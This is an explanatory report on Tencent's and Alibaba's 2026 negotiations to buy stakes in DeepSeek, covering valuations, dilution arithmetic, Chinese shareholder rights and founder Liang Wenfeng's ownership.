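# Tencent's and Alibaba's talks to buy stakes in DeepSeek, April–May 2026

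## DeepSeek's ownership and its refusal of outside money before April 2026

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that develops open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In April and May 2026, two of China's largest technology companies, Tencent and Alibaba, held talks about buying part of it. DeepSeek had never taken money from an outside investor before then. According to press reports, Tencent proposed to buy up to 20 percent, which was more than DeepSeek wanted to sell. Fortune (2026) reported that Tencent invested in June, in a $7.4 billion funding round, without voting rights and with a promise not to sell for five years. Alibaba did not invest.

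The talks bear on how much a large technology company can influence an AI developer by investing in it. Most public information about them comes from journalists' unnamed sources, so the reliability of each claim depends partly on how many people support it and how close they were to the negotiations.

### The founder, the hedge fund and the two technology companies

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023 and runs it as chief executive. He made his fortune at High-Flyer, a hedge fund he started with two university classmates, which uses machine learning to trade Chinese shares. Fortune (2025) wrote that High-Flyer profited from the impulsive trading of China's retail investors, then suffered losses after regulators cracked down on funds of its type, though it still reportedly managed $8 billion. Most of that money belongs to clients. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer's April 2023 announcement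 that it would branch out into research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

High-Flyer gave DeepSeek computing power as well as cash. In 2021, before the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, High-Flyer built a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors for about 1 billion yuan, roughly $150 million at the time.

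Accounts differ on whose money paid for DeepSeek after that. In April 2026 The Information, a US technology news site, reported that High-Flyer owned the company and had financed it so far. In June it wrote that DeepSeek had relied entirely on Liang's personal wealth. The difference matters little for the question of control. Nover noted in *DeepSeek says no to outside investment* that High-Flyer had spun DeepSeek off as a separate company but that Liang effectively controlled it through the fund, and he held a large majority of the shares.

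Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, and Alibaba is best known for online shopping. Both also rent out computing power through cloud businesses and train their own language models, so each was both a possible supplier to DeepSeek and a competitor. In May 2024, DeepSeek released its V2 model at 1 yuan per million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Tencent, Alibaba and others then cut their own prices, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of an interview with Liang.

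After DeepSeek's R1 model became a worldwide success in January 2025, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu all began to use its technology, The Information reported that March. They did not need a stake in DeepSeek to do so, because R1's licence let anyone run the model and build products on it.

### The financial terms

A stake is the percentage of a company's equity that an investor owns. Shares normally come with voting rights, which let an investor vote on shareholder decisions such as who sits on the board, but an agreement can separate voting rights from ownership. An investor could own 10 percent of a company and receive 10 percent of the proceeds if it is sold, but have no vote on whether to sell it.

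When a company raises money it usually issues new shares, and the price of those shares implies a value for the whole company. Suppose that a founder and new investors agree that a company is worth $9 billion, and the investors then put in $1 billion. The pre-money valuation is $9 billion. The post-money valuation, which includes the new cash, is $10 billion. The investors' stake is the new money divided by the post-money valuation:

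stake = new money / (pre-money valuation + new money) = 1 / (9 + 1) = 10 percent

The founder keeps the same number of shares, but dilution makes them a smaller percentage of the total. If the new shares make up 10 percent of the total after the deal, a founder who held 80 percent before it holds 80 × 0.9 = 72 percent afterward. Journalists often report a single "valuation" without specifying whether it includes the new investment. This hardly matters for a small round, but it can change the implied stake by a percentage point or more in a large one.

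A strategic investor has a business interest in the company besides the financial return. For example, a cloud provider might buy a stake in an AI developer and hope to sell it computing power. A pension fund normally invests only for the return.

"Independence" has three senses in discussions of such deals, and a company can lose one while keeping the others:

- Control of shareholder votes. A founder with 72 percent of the votes can outvote all the other shareholders together on ordinary decisions.
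- Freedom to set research and release policy. A company that decides for itself whether to publish its next model has this freedom. It loses some of it if it signs a contract giving an investor a veto over publication, even if that investor has no votes.
- Freedom from reliance on one supplier or distributor. A developer that trains every model on one company's cloud lacks this freedom, whoever owns its shares.

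### The refusals

Liang's best-known explanation for not raising money comes from the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated. Asked about financing plans, he said there were none in the short term and added, "Money has never been the problem for us." He said the problem was the American ban on shipping advanced chips to China. He also denied that more investment produces more innovation, arguing that if it did, the big companies would already have a monopoly on innovation. On this view, an investor's cash would have done little for DeepSeek, because it could not legally buy the chips it lacked. Selling shares would also not have ended its reliance on a foreign supplier.

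He also said DeepSeek would not switch to closed models, because a strong technical community around its work mattered more and publishing research helped to attract talented people. In the interview, he ruled out financing only "in the short term" and said that nothing prevented DeepSeek from developing applications if it had to. A later Chinese article, translated by Sinocism (2026), described his position in more absolute terms, as a rule of no fundraising, no stock market listing and no commercialisation.

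DeepSeek had looked for venture capital before its success, but investors declined, according to Quartz's *DeepSeek's founder isn't interested in investors for now*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report of March 2025. DeepSeek therefore funded itself at least partly out of necessity at first, and by choice once R1 had made it famous and investors approached it.

The Journal's report is the main account of that second period. *Investors Want a Piece of DeepSeek. Its Founder Says Not Now* (2025), the version printed in the Indian newspaper Mint, cites people familiar with the matter who gave two reasons for Liang's reluctance. He feared that outsiders would interfere in DeepSeek's decisions, and he was wary of investors linked to the government because he thought a connection to Beijing would make it harder to win users abroad. He also did not want to charge for the core models. According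 to Nover, Liang hesitated to accept any investment that might end free and open access. The fear of interference concerns both shareholder votes and release policy, but even a passive government shareholder could put off foreign customers.

It is less clear how hard Tencent and Alibaba tried to invest in early 2025. Nover listed both among the companies that had tried. The Mint text reports only that executives from the two companies had met Liang to discuss "potential cooperation", which might mean a share purchase, a cloud contract or a joint product. Quartz likewise wrote of possible collaborations. A rumour of an Alibaba investment also circulated in February 2025. The Information later reported that DeepSeek had turned down several offers from top venture capital firms and "tech giants", which supports Nover's reading, though the article's opening paragraphs do not name the giants.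 It is safe to conclude that both companies courted DeepSeek in 2025 and that neither got a stake, but it remains uncertain whether either proposed a price.

### Why DeepSeek changed course

By April 2026 DeepSeek was looking for investors. The press has offered at least three explanations, and they imply very different amounts of money.

The earliest reported reason for the sale was to set a benchmark for the value of employees' stock options. According to gentic.news's summary of a South China Morning Post report, DeepSeek planned to sell no more than 3 percent of its equity for this purpose. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. If the fixed price is $10 and the share rises to $25, the option is worth $15. Employees at a listed company can look up the share price. According to an industry insider cited in *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors*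 (Liu, 2026), the value of DeepSeek's options rested entirely on the company's own internal figure, and sought-after researchers would discount that figure until an outside institution had paid it.

The Chinese rivals Zhipu AI and MiniMax had such prices because they had listed in Hong Kong, where the market valued them at about $47 billion and $27 billion, according to crossingriver, in *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*. Industry estimates in Liu's article put competing pay packages at least double DeepSeek's. Luo Fuli, who had helped design the V2 model, had left for the phone maker Xiaomi, Ruan Chong for a driving-software company, and Guo Daya reportedly for ByteDance. The insider thought the remedy came "too late".

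Liang's terms for investors fit this explanation. According to the journalist Liu Jing's account of the negotiations, *DeepSeek Financing Story* (2026), Liang's most important demand of both companies and venture funds was that they not hire away DeepSeek's employees or encourage them to found start-ups. A founder worried mainly about cash would more likely have bargained hardest over price.

Reuters gave computing more weight. On 6 May, in a report carried by The Standard, its sources said that DeepSeek could raise $3 billion to $4 billion to expand its computing capacity and improve employee benefits. Reuters noted that developers had moved on from cheap chatbots to agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and need far more computing power. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April and built for such work, trailed the best American and Chinese models in outside evaluations.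 An AI entrepreneur also told Liu that Liang could not subsidise DeepSeek indefinitely with money from the hedge fund High-Flyer.

The third explanation appeared on 26 June, after the round had closed. Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told The Information that he changed his mind because of Anthropic's April release of a preview of Mythos, a model that the company said could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. These sources claimed to know Liang's own reasoning, which the other reports mostly inferred from DeepSeek's situation. But the first reports of fundraising also date from April, and they described a sale of only 3 percent, an odd response if Mythos had alarmed Liang into seeking outside money at all. The account better explains why the round grew from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions.

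Remarks attributed to Liang appear to conflict on whether DeepSeek had enough capital. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, published a translation of a purported transcript of his meeting with investors in May. In one answer he says that DeepSeek's capital cannot support as much high-quality data labelling as American companies pay for. In another he says that existing capital is enough to expand at the fastest possible pace and that the real limit is time. The answers are consistent if "existing capital" included the new investors' money, which is possible because the round was nearly settled by then. The publisher warned that Liang had not confirmed the recording, and *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) described comments from that period only as "widely attributed" to him.

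The motives can all be genuine, but they call for deals of different sizes. To set a price for options, a company needs only one credible outside buyer, and selling more than a few percent adds dilution without making the price a much better benchmark. Paying for computing would take a larger sale. High-Flyer's 2021 cluster alone had cost about $150 million, so a few hundred million dollars would have done little to help DeepSeek compete with rivals that were spending billions. The round that Reuters described, $3 billion to $4 billion at a valuation of up to $50 billion, would have meant selling roughly 6 to 8 percent, at least twice the ceiling in the South China Morning Post's report. Better pay could justify either a small or a large sale, depending on whether DeepSeek meant to offer options with a believable value or to match its rivals' salaries in cash.

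### The report of 17 April

On 17 April 2026, The Information reported, citing five people, that DeepSeek was in talks to raise outside capital for the first time. The initial figures, at least $300 million at a valuation of at least $10 billion, came from only two people, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Seeks to Raise Money at $10B-Plus Valuation* (2026). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

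The figures are consistent with the plan to sell no more than 3 percent. An investment of $300 million would have bought exactly 3 percent if $10 billion was the post-money valuation, and about 2.9 percent if it was the pre-money valuation. Both sums were minimums, but DeepSeek could not have raised much more than $300 million under a 3 percent ceiling without a higher valuation. Raising the eventual $7.4 billion within that ceiling would have required a valuation of about $247 billion. The plan, as summarized on gentic.news, also included large state-backed funds, although Liang had been wary of government-linked money a year earlier.

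Liang put 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) of his own money into the June round, according to the article that Sinocism translated. This suggests that the original $300 million target had little to do with a shortage of cash. If he had even a tenth of the 20 billion yuan available in April, he could have covered that target himself, but his own money would not have given employees a price for their options set by outside investors.

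## Tencent's proposal to take up to 20 percent

### The reports of 22 and 23 April

Almost everything known about Tencent's first proposal comes from two news reports published a day apart. On Wednesday 22 April 2026, five days after its first story on the fundraising, The Information reported that Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest in DeepSeek. It cited four people with knowledge of the talks, but only one of them gave the new valuation of more than $20 billion, double the minimum in the earlier story. That person linked the increase to strong interest from investors in their first discussions with DeepSeek. Sing Tao Headline's *据报腾讯、阿里洽谈投资DeepSeek 估值逾200亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, described the talks as preliminary and added that DeepSeek might enlarge the round, but gave no percentage for either company.

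Bloomberg reported the next day that, according to one person familiar with the talks, Tencent had proposed taking a stake of up to 20 percent in the funding round and DeepSeek was reluctant to give up so much control. The same person said that listed rivals such as MiniMax, valued at about $40 billion, served as a benchmark for DeepSeek's valuation. Alibaba was also negotiating, but its terms were unclear. The parties had not agreed on a deal or a final valuation. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah carried the Bloomberg report in Arabic.

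Tencent proposed to take "up to" 20 percent, so it may have been willing to accept less from the start. Bloomberg's source also spoke of control, although an investor can own shares without votes. Bloomberg did not report what voting rights Tencent wanted or whether it asked for a board seat, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek objected to the size of the stake or to the votes that would normally come with it.

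### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that Tencent was negotiating is good. Three newsrooms each found someone who described it as a prospective investor, although few people know the details of a private negotiation and some of them may have spoken to more than one newsroom. On 22 April Reuters repeated The Information's report but could not independently verify it, and none of the three companies immediately responded to its questions, according to the version in The Standard. Two weeks later, Reuters' own sources said that Tencent had been in talks to invest. Tencent declined to comment, The Standard reported.

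The 20 percent figure is much less well supported. It comes from one person, whom Bloomberg did not name because the negotiations were private, and the Reuters report of early May does not repeat it. The description "familiar with the talks" could fit an employee of Tencent or DeepSeek, an adviser, or another investor. Someone on DeepSeek's side might have wanted other bidders to know that Tencent was asking for a fifth of the company. The claim could still be true, but these doubts about the source are a reason to treat the number as a reported opening position rather than an established offer.

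Other reporting gives some support to the account of DeepSeek's reluctance. The 3 percent ceiling reported by the South China Morning Post would have given it an obvious reason to resist a single investor who wanted nearly seven times as much. Three days before Bloomberg's report, the industry insider quoted by Liu had also predicted that DeepSeek's terms would probably be exceptionally strict.

Some later articles made DeepSeek sound more opposed to the proposal than Bloomberg had. The Hong Kong news site HK01 stayed close to Bloomberg's meaning, writing in Chinese that DeepSeek did not much want to give up such a large share of control. The Arabic text likewise described DeepSeek as having reservations. But *Tencent and Alibaba explore investment in DeepSeek amid rising AI competition*, an English rewrite in The Mainstream, described DeepSeek as "not willing" to give up that much control.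 The website Tech Jacks Solutions wrote that DeepSeek had "already rejected" the offer, but later in the same article attributed the rejection to social media and acknowledged that no primary reporting had confirmed it. The article also credited Reuters with the $20 billion valuation, which Reuters had repeated from The Information.

If DeepSeek had refused Tencent outright in April, one side must have reopened the talks for Tencent to be in them in May. The talks could have continued without a break if DeepSeek was only reluctant. The Reuters report fits reluctance better, since it mentions no break.

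### What a 20 percent stake would have cost

Neither report gave a price for the stake. The sums in this part are calculated from the reported valuations, and no source has confirmed them. They assume DeepSeek would have issued new shares to Tencent.

If $20 billion was the post-money valuation, 20 percent would have cost 0.20 × 20 = $4 billion. If it was the pre-money valuation, Tencent's payment, x, has to equal a fifth of the enlarged total:

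x / (20 + x) = 0.20, so x = $5 billion

The same method gives $8 billion or $10 billion at the $40 billion benchmark. The table also includes the lower valuation from the first report and the higher one that Reuters published in May.

| Valuation of DeepSeek | Cost of 20 percent if the valuation is post-money | Cost of 20 percent if the valuation is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (17 April) | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
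| $20 billion (22 April) | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| $40 billion (benchmark, 23 April) | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| $50 billion (upper figure, early May) | $10 billion | $12.5 billion |

All of these sums are far larger than the $300 million that DeepSeek first sought. At the new $20 billion valuation, which Bloomberg reported alongside that target, $300 million would have bought about 1.5 percent of the company. Tencent's proposal would have raised at least 13 times as much at the same valuation. Tencent was therefore proposing a different kind of round, in which DeepSeek would have sold a large stake to one company instead of a small one to establish a share price.

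The cost would have been considerable for Tencent too. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, Tencent planned to double its investment in AI to more than 36 billion yuan ($5.2 billion) in 2026. A $4 billion stake would have been about three quarters of that amount, and an $8 billion stake would have exceeded it by about half, though Tencent did not have to pay for shares out of its AI budget.

Tencent could in principle have bought existing shares from Liang or High-Flyer instead. At a $20 billion valuation the price would again have been $4 billion, but the money would have gone to the sellers, leaving DeepSeek nothing extra to spend on computing. With new shares, DeepSeek would have received the money and every existing owner's percentage would have fallen by a fifth. An owner with 80 percent, for example, would have dropped to 64 percent, which is still a majority, although a fifth of a company's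 votes can give a shareholder some legal power.

The range of prices was wide because investors disagreed about what DeepSeek was worth. According to HK01, The Wall Street Journal reported that early discussions had valued it at $10 billion to $30 billion. Some potential investors compared it with Moonshot AI, a private Chinese developer valued at $18 billion in its latest round. A fifth of DeepSeek at that value would have cost $3.6 billion, less than half the price at Bloomberg's benchmark. DeepSeek was hard to value partly because it had concentrated on open models and had no mature source of revenue.

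The $40 billion benchmark is also ambiguous in the translated versions of Bloomberg's report, where it could be either MiniMax's market value or the value the negotiators had in mind for DeepSeek. Crossingriver's estimate put MiniMax at only about $27 billion, and a fifth of that would be $5.4 billion. The $8 billion figure is therefore best read as the price of a 20 percent stake if DeepSeek was worth $40 billion, and it does not show that Tencent had agreed to that valuation.

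### What Tencent stood to gain

Tencent did not publicly explain its proposal, so accounts of its motives are inferences from its business. The most direct commercial motive was cloud computing. Bloomberg compared Tencent and Alibaba with Microsoft and Amazon, which also supply computing power to start-ups that need data centres. DeepSeek needed more computing power for its expansion into AI agents, an area in which it had advertised more than a dozen jobs.

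An investor that also sells computing can get part of its money back as revenue. Suppose that Tencent paid $4 billion for new shares and DeepSeek then spent $1 billion of the money on Tencent's servers. Tencent would record $1 billion in sales and still own the whole stake. It would have to pay to run the servers, so not all of the $1 billion would be profit, but an investor without a cloud business would get no such sales. None of the April reports said that Tencent asked DeepSeek to sign a cloud contract. Such a contract could make DeepSeek more reliant on one supplier, even if Liang kept a majority of the votes.

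Tencent also used DeepSeek's models in its products. Its chairman, Pony Ma, made the final decision to integrate R1 and the earlier V3 model into Yuanbao, the company's main chatbot app, according to Caixin's *Alibaba, Tencent’s Expansion Into AI Creates Opportunities* (2025). In February 2025, Tencent was testing its own reasoning model while also offering DeepSeek's, as Lin reported in *China’s Tencent says its trialling own AI reasoning model alongside DeepSeek* (2025).

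Tencent could already use R1 under its open licence, so access to the models is a weak reason to buy a fifth of the company. A stake could have been worth more if it brought early access to unreleased models or help from DeepSeek's engineers. It might also have protected Tencent if DeepSeek ever stopped releasing its best models openly. The reports do not list these possible benefits as terms that Tencent requested.

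DeepSeek's technical knowledge may have mattered more to Tencent than its models. The Information reported on 28 April that Tencent's latest model, Hy3, had won positive reviews from developers, but that employees had used Claude, from the American competitor Anthropic, to help evaluate and fine-tune it. A closer relationship with DeepSeek could have given Tencent a domestic source of expertise, but Tencent would have had a right to DeepSeek's unpublished research only if the investment agreement included one.

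Competition with Alibaba is the third likely motive. In March, The Information described Tencent as trying to catch up in Chinese AI. It reported, citing four people, that Tencent was secretly building an agent for WeChat in the hope of overtaking Alibaba and ByteDance. Tencent was also developing QClaw, a product based on the open-source agent software OpenClaw that users could control through WeChat. Such agents need a capable model. DeepSeek had one of the best-known Chinese models, and WeChat could give it an enormous number of users.

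A large stake might also have kept Alibaba from gaining a similar position, but Tencent may have cared more about securing a stake for itself. Alibaba was negotiating to join the same round, and the two companies had already both invested in another developer, MiniMax.

Reuters Breakingviews columnist Katrina Hamlin gave a slightly different list of benefits in June. In *DeepSeek's A-list investors tick three boxes*, she wrote that backing DeepSeek could bring Tencent revenue and know-how and please the government in Beijing. The political motive had become more plausible in May, when China's national AI fund entered talks to lead the round. But Hamlin was discussing the much smaller investment that Tencent was by then expected to make, and most of these benefits do not require a 20 percent stake. A company can win a cloud customer or government goodwill with a small stake, or even with none.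 A larger stake mainly increases the investor's share of any gain in value and, if it carries votes, its influence over the company. The size of Tencent's proposal suggests that it also wanted at least one of those two.

DeepSeek was in a strong position to resist Tencent's terms because it did not have to accept them to complete a $300 million round. High-Flyer's funds had returned about 57 percent in 2025, and it managed more than 70 billion yuan, according to Sing Tao Headline. Liang could not spend clients' money on DeepSeek, but a fund manager normally earns higher fees after a good year. Shunwei Capital, a venture firm backed by Xiaomi's founder Lei Jun, was also talking to DeepSeek, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by HK01.

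### From 20 percent to about 2 percent

DeepSeek's valuation kept rising after Tencent's proposal. On 6 May the Financial Times put it at about $45 billion, and Reuters' sources said it could reach $50 billion. Some investors had expected a disappointing release of DeepSeek's next model to hurt the valuation badly, according to the Wall Street Journal's report in HK01. V4 then fell short of the best competing models, yet the reported valuation more than doubled in the two weeks after 22 April. Demand for the shares seems to have mattered more than the model's test results.

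Tencent was still in the talks at this point, but its April proposal was now too large for the round. At a $50 billion valuation, 20 percent in new shares would have cost at least $10 billion, more than twice the $4 billion that Reuters' sources gave as the upper limit for the whole round. DeepSeek would not have needed to formally reject a 20 percent stake, because it planned to issue so few shares that Tencent could have reached 20 percent only if an existing owner also sold some.

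The round then grew again. On 8 May, The Information reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of the talks, that DeepSeek hoped to raise up to 50 billion yuan and that Liang planned to contribute the most himself. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek reportedly seeks over $7 billion in funding, setting Chinese AI record* (2026) put the total at about $7.35 billion and reported that the fundraising had prompted DeepSeek to speed up its efforts to earn revenue. At a post-money valuation of $50 billion, the entire round would have bought 14.7 percent of the company. Liang eventually supplied 20 billion yuan, leaving 30 billion yuan for outside investors. At the same valuation, that would have bought them about 8.8 percent in total, less than half of what Tencent alone had reportedly proposed to take in April.

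Tencent's reported offer in May was 6 billion yuan, or about $880 million, for about 2 percent. These figures imply that the whole company was worth around 300 billion yuan, or $44 billion, which is close to the Financial Times' valuation. The same 6 billion yuan would have bought a larger stake if Tencent had been able to invest at the earlier prices:

| Post-money valuation | Stake for 6 billion yuan (about $880 million) |
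|---|---|
| $10 billion | 8.8 percent |
| $20 billion | 4.4 percent |
| $44 billion | 2.0 percent |
| $50 billion | 1.8 percent |

The same sum buys a smaller percentage at a higher valuation, but this explains only part of Tencent's move from 20 percent to 2 percent. If Tencent had been prepared to spend $4 billion in April, that sum would still have bought about 9 percent at a $44 billion valuation. The rest of the fall would have come from Tencent cutting its investment to less than a quarter of that amount. If Tencent instead had a price close to the $40 billion benchmark in mind, the valuation hardly changed and nearly all of the fall came from the smaller investment.

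It is unclear whether Tencent or DeepSeek wanted the investment to be smaller. Tencent may have decided that DeepSeek was too expensive, or that a large stake was not worth buying without influence. DeepSeek may have limited how much any one technology company could invest. The second explanation fits better with DeepSeek's reported reluctance in April and Liang's decision to take the largest part of the round himself. Tencent's planned investment also grew again once its stake was small. By early June it was expected to invest 10 billion yuan at a valuation of about 350 billion yuan, according to Bloomberg's *China's DeepSeek close to sealing US$7 bil funding in historic AI deal*. That would give it a stake of just under 3 percent.

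## What 20 percent would have given Tencent, and Liang's capital increase of 27 April

According to Bloomberg's source, DeepSeek was reluctant to give up the control that would go with a 20 percent stake. Chinese company law gives a shareholder of that size fairly little control. Tencent could have inspected DeepSeek's records and forced it to hold a shareholders' meeting, but it would have needed other shareholders' support to pass or block anything there. A contract could have given Tencent much more control. Four days after Bloomberg's report, Liang raised his own direct holding to 34 percent, slightly more than the third that can block major decisions.

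### Shareholders' powers under Chinese law

DeepSeek's operating company in Hangzhou is a limited liability company, according to a January 2025 profile by the data-analysis firm Exovera, based on Chinese company records. Under the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (revised 2023), in effect since July 2024, shareholders in such a company vote in proportion to their capital contributions unless its articles of association, the company's internal rules, provide otherwise. The table assumes that DeepSeek's articles follow this default and that Tencent would have held its shares directly.

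| Share of the votes | What the shareholder can do | Does 20 percent reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Inspect company records | Yes |
| One tenth or more | Require a shareholders' meeting | Yes |
| More than one third | Block major changes | No |
| More than half | Pass ordinary resolutions, such as electing directors | No |
| Two thirds or more | Pass major changes | No |

Even the smallest shareholder may read and copy the minutes of shareholders' meetings, the board's resolutions and the financial reports. To see the underlying account books and vouchers, a shareholder must apply in writing and state a purpose. The company can refuse if it has good reason to think that the purpose is improper and could harm it, and the shareholder can then sue. The same rights cover wholly owned subsidiaries, including DeepSeek's in Beijing. These records could be valuable to a competitor like Tencent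 because they might show what DeepSeek pays for computing and for researchers, but a 3 percent stake would have given Tencent the same right to see them as a 20 percent stake.

A shareholder with at least one tenth of the votes can require a meeting, and can call and chair it themselves if the directors and then the supervisors fail to call it. This right would have given Tencent a formal way to raise a complaint, though Liang could still have voted down whatever it proposed.

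Major changes need two thirds of the votes, so anyone with more than one third can block them. These changes include amending the articles, increasing or reducing the registered capital, and merging, splitting or dissolving the company. The power to block capital increases would matter most to an AI developer, because it has to increase its registered capital each time it sells new shares. With 20 percent, Tencent would have needed allies with at least another 13.4 percent to block a change. Alibaba could have supplied those votes if it had bought a large stake in the same round, but no source reports that the two competitors planned to vote together.

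Publishing a model is not on the list of major changes. The law leaves business plans to the board of directors, where each director has one vote and a majority decides. Shareholders elect the directors by simple majority, so a 20 percent shareholder has no automatic right to a seat. DeepSeek may not have had a board, since small companies can have a single director instead, and Exovera lists only one executive director, Pei Tian, and one supervisor. Without further rights, Tencent could have done little about DeepSeek's research or its policy of open release.

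### Negotiated rights and the accounting rule

Investors in private companies usually negotiate for rights beyond those the law gives them, commonly a board seat and a veto over decisions such as selling the company or issuing shares. A contractual veto over new shares lets an investor with 5 percent block a fundraising round, which a 20 percent stake alone does not allow. No source reports any such terms in Tencent's proposal.

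The IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 28 Investments in Associates and Joint Ventures* (IAS 28) applies to companies that report under international standards, as Tencent does. It presumes that an investor with 20 percent or more of the voting power has "significant influence", meaning the power to participate in a company's financial and operating policy decisions without controlling them. It presumes that an investor with less than 20 percent does not have this influence. Clear evidence can overturn either presumption, and an investor can have significant influence even if another investor holds a majority.

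An investor with significant influence normally uses the equity method and includes its share of the other company's profit or loss in its own results. If Tencent had held 20 percent and DeepSeek had lost $1 billion in a year, Tencent would have reported $200 million of that loss.

Because IAS 28 only describes influence, crossing from 19.9 to 20 percent would have given Tencent no new power over DeepSeek. The presumption of significant influence also depends on votes, so a 20 percent stake without votes would not have triggered it. A smaller investor can still have significant influence if it has a board seat, exchanges managers with the company, supplies essential technical information or does a large amount of business with it. A big cloud contract between Tencent and DeepSeek could have counted as evidence of such influence. There is no report that Tencent chose its figure with this rule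 in mind, and "up to" 20 percent would have let it stay just below the threshold.

### The change registered on 27 April

Registered capital is the amount that shareholders have committed to contribute, as recorded in the company registry. It determines each owner's percentage but is a poor measure of what a company is worth. On 27 April 2026, DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 10 million to 15 million yuan. Liu Xiaojie reported in *DeepSeek Founder Raises Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital*, citing the company database Tianyancha, that Liang had funded the whole increase. The Standard's *DeepSeek increases registered capital by over 50pc* took the same capital figures from a competing database, Qichacha.

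Before the change, Liang directly held 100,000 yuan of the capital, or 1 percent. The other 99 percent belonged to Ningbo Cheng'en, a limited partnership. In a limited partnership, a general partner makes the decisions and the limited partners supply money without managing. The partnership kept its 9.9 million yuan of capital while Liang's rose to 5.1 million:

Liang's direct holding = 5.1 / 15 = 34 percent

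Ningbo Cheng'en's holding = 9.9 / 15 = 66 percent

Major changes required a two-thirds majority. With 34 percent, Liang could block one in his own name. The partnership's 66 percent was just too little to pass one alone, though its earlier 99 percent had been enough. DigiTimes' *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* described Liang's new holding as a veto.

The veto was of limited use while Liang also controlled the partnership. World Journal's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*, relaying the Chinese outlet Jiemian, put his share of the votes at 100 percent, counting the partnership's as his, so he did not need a one-third veto to stop a resolution. His direct holding would have mattered if he had lost control of the partnership, for example through a dispute with the High-Flyer colleagues who owned part of it, but no source reports such a dispute.

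### How much of DeepSeek Liang owned

Most reports put Liang's total interest after the change at 84.29 percent, counting his direct holding and his share of the partnership's stake. But the figure predates the change. Exovera's profile included it in January 2025, and Gülen (2025), in *Why DeepSeek’s CEO is turning down millions in funding*, gave 84 percent that March, with the rest belonging to people connected to High-Flyer. GMT Eight's *DeepSeek’s $10 Billion Valuation Financing Rumor And Four Layers Of Logical Judgment* (2026) repeated 84.29 percent six days before the capital increase.

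Liang's total stake should have risen when he took up all of the new capital. It could have stayed at 84.29 percent only if his share of the partnership had fallen from about 84.1 to 76.2 percent at almost the same time.

Exovera's records make it possible to reconstruct the older figure. Liang owned 50.1 percent of Ningbo Cheng'en directly. Two other entities owned the remaining 49.9 percent, and the profile gives 68.21 percent for each of them in a table of High-Flyer's affiliates. If that was Liang's share of both entities, the sums are:

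Liang's share of the partnership = 50.1 + 49.9 × 0.6821 = 84.1 percent

Total interest before 27 April = 1 + 99 × 0.841 = 84.3 percent

Total interest after 27 April = 34 + 66 × 0.841 = 89.5 percent

The second line matches the published figure of 84.29 percent, which suggests that the figure was correct for the old capital structure and that later reports kept using it. Huxiu's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) still gave it in July, after outside investors had invested about 30 billion yuan and diluted the existing shareholders' stakes.

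Later evidence supports 89.5 percent. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that Liang had owned nearly 90 percent before the June round, according to United Daily News' *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 估值在中國AI新創企業中最高*. The registry offers a more exact test. DeepSeek's registered capital was about 16.45 million yuan after that round and 19.92 million after a second round in November, IT Home reported. An 89.5 percent interest in the April capital amounts to 13.43 million yuan. If Liang received none of the capital added later, his interest would be:

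After the June round = 13.43 / 16.45 = about 81.6 percent

After the November round = 13.43 / 19.92 = 67.4 percent

Registration filings cited by Bloomberg put Liang's share at 81.65 percent and then 67.4 percent, according to United Daily News' *AI造富！DeepSeek創辦人梁文鋒身價飆至550億美元*. Starting from 84.29 percent would give only 76.9 and 63.5 percent. The reports do not explain why the 20 billion yuan Liang put into the June round added nothing to his registered share. But if he had received new capital in proportion to that money, an 84.29 percent interest would have ended at about 80.3 percent, which does not match the filing. Sing Tao Headline's *DeepSeek梁文锋成全球AI创办人首富 身家360亿美元 持股高达78%* (2026) reported Bloomberg's July estimate of about 78 percent, but Bloomberg's November figures are more reliable because they come from the filings.

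If the 89.5 percent figure is right, the April increase cut the other owners' combined interest from 15.7 to 10.5 percent. At the $20 billion valuation then under discussion, the difference was worth about $1 billion, although registered capital rose by only 5 million yuan, or roughly $730,000. A company can charge more for new shares than the amount it registers as capital, and the reports do not say whether Liang paid more or compensated his colleagues in some other way.

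### What a new share issue would have done to Liang's position

If new shares made up 20 percent of the enlarged company and Liang bought none of them, dilution would cut an 84.29 percent interest to 84.29 × 0.80 = 67.4 percent. The table compares this with the 3 percent sale that DeepSeek reportedly planned at first, and repeats the calculation for the corrected interest, the votes and Liang's direct holding.

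| Liang's position | Before the issue | After a 3 percent issue | After a 20 percent issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published total interest | 84.29 percent | 81.8 percent | 67.4 percent |
| Total interest corrected for 27 April | 89.5 percent | 86.8 percent | 71.6 percent |
| Votes, including the partnership's | 100 percent | 97 percent | 80 percent |
| Direct holding | 34 percent | 33.0 percent | 27.2 percent |

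Tencent's proposal was less dangerous than the published figure makes it look, because that figure measures Liang's total financial interest in DeepSeek and not his votes. His voting power depended on who cast the partnership's votes. If he cast all of them, he would have had 80 percent of the vote after selling Tencent a fifth of the company, and could then have issued up to another 16.7 percent to other investors and kept a two-thirds majority. A financial interest of 67.4 percent, by contrast, is barely above two thirds, and issuing just over 1 percent more would take it below. (Liang's registered interest after the November round was also 67.4 percent, but this is a coincidence, as that figure followed two rounds and a starting point of 89.5 percent.)

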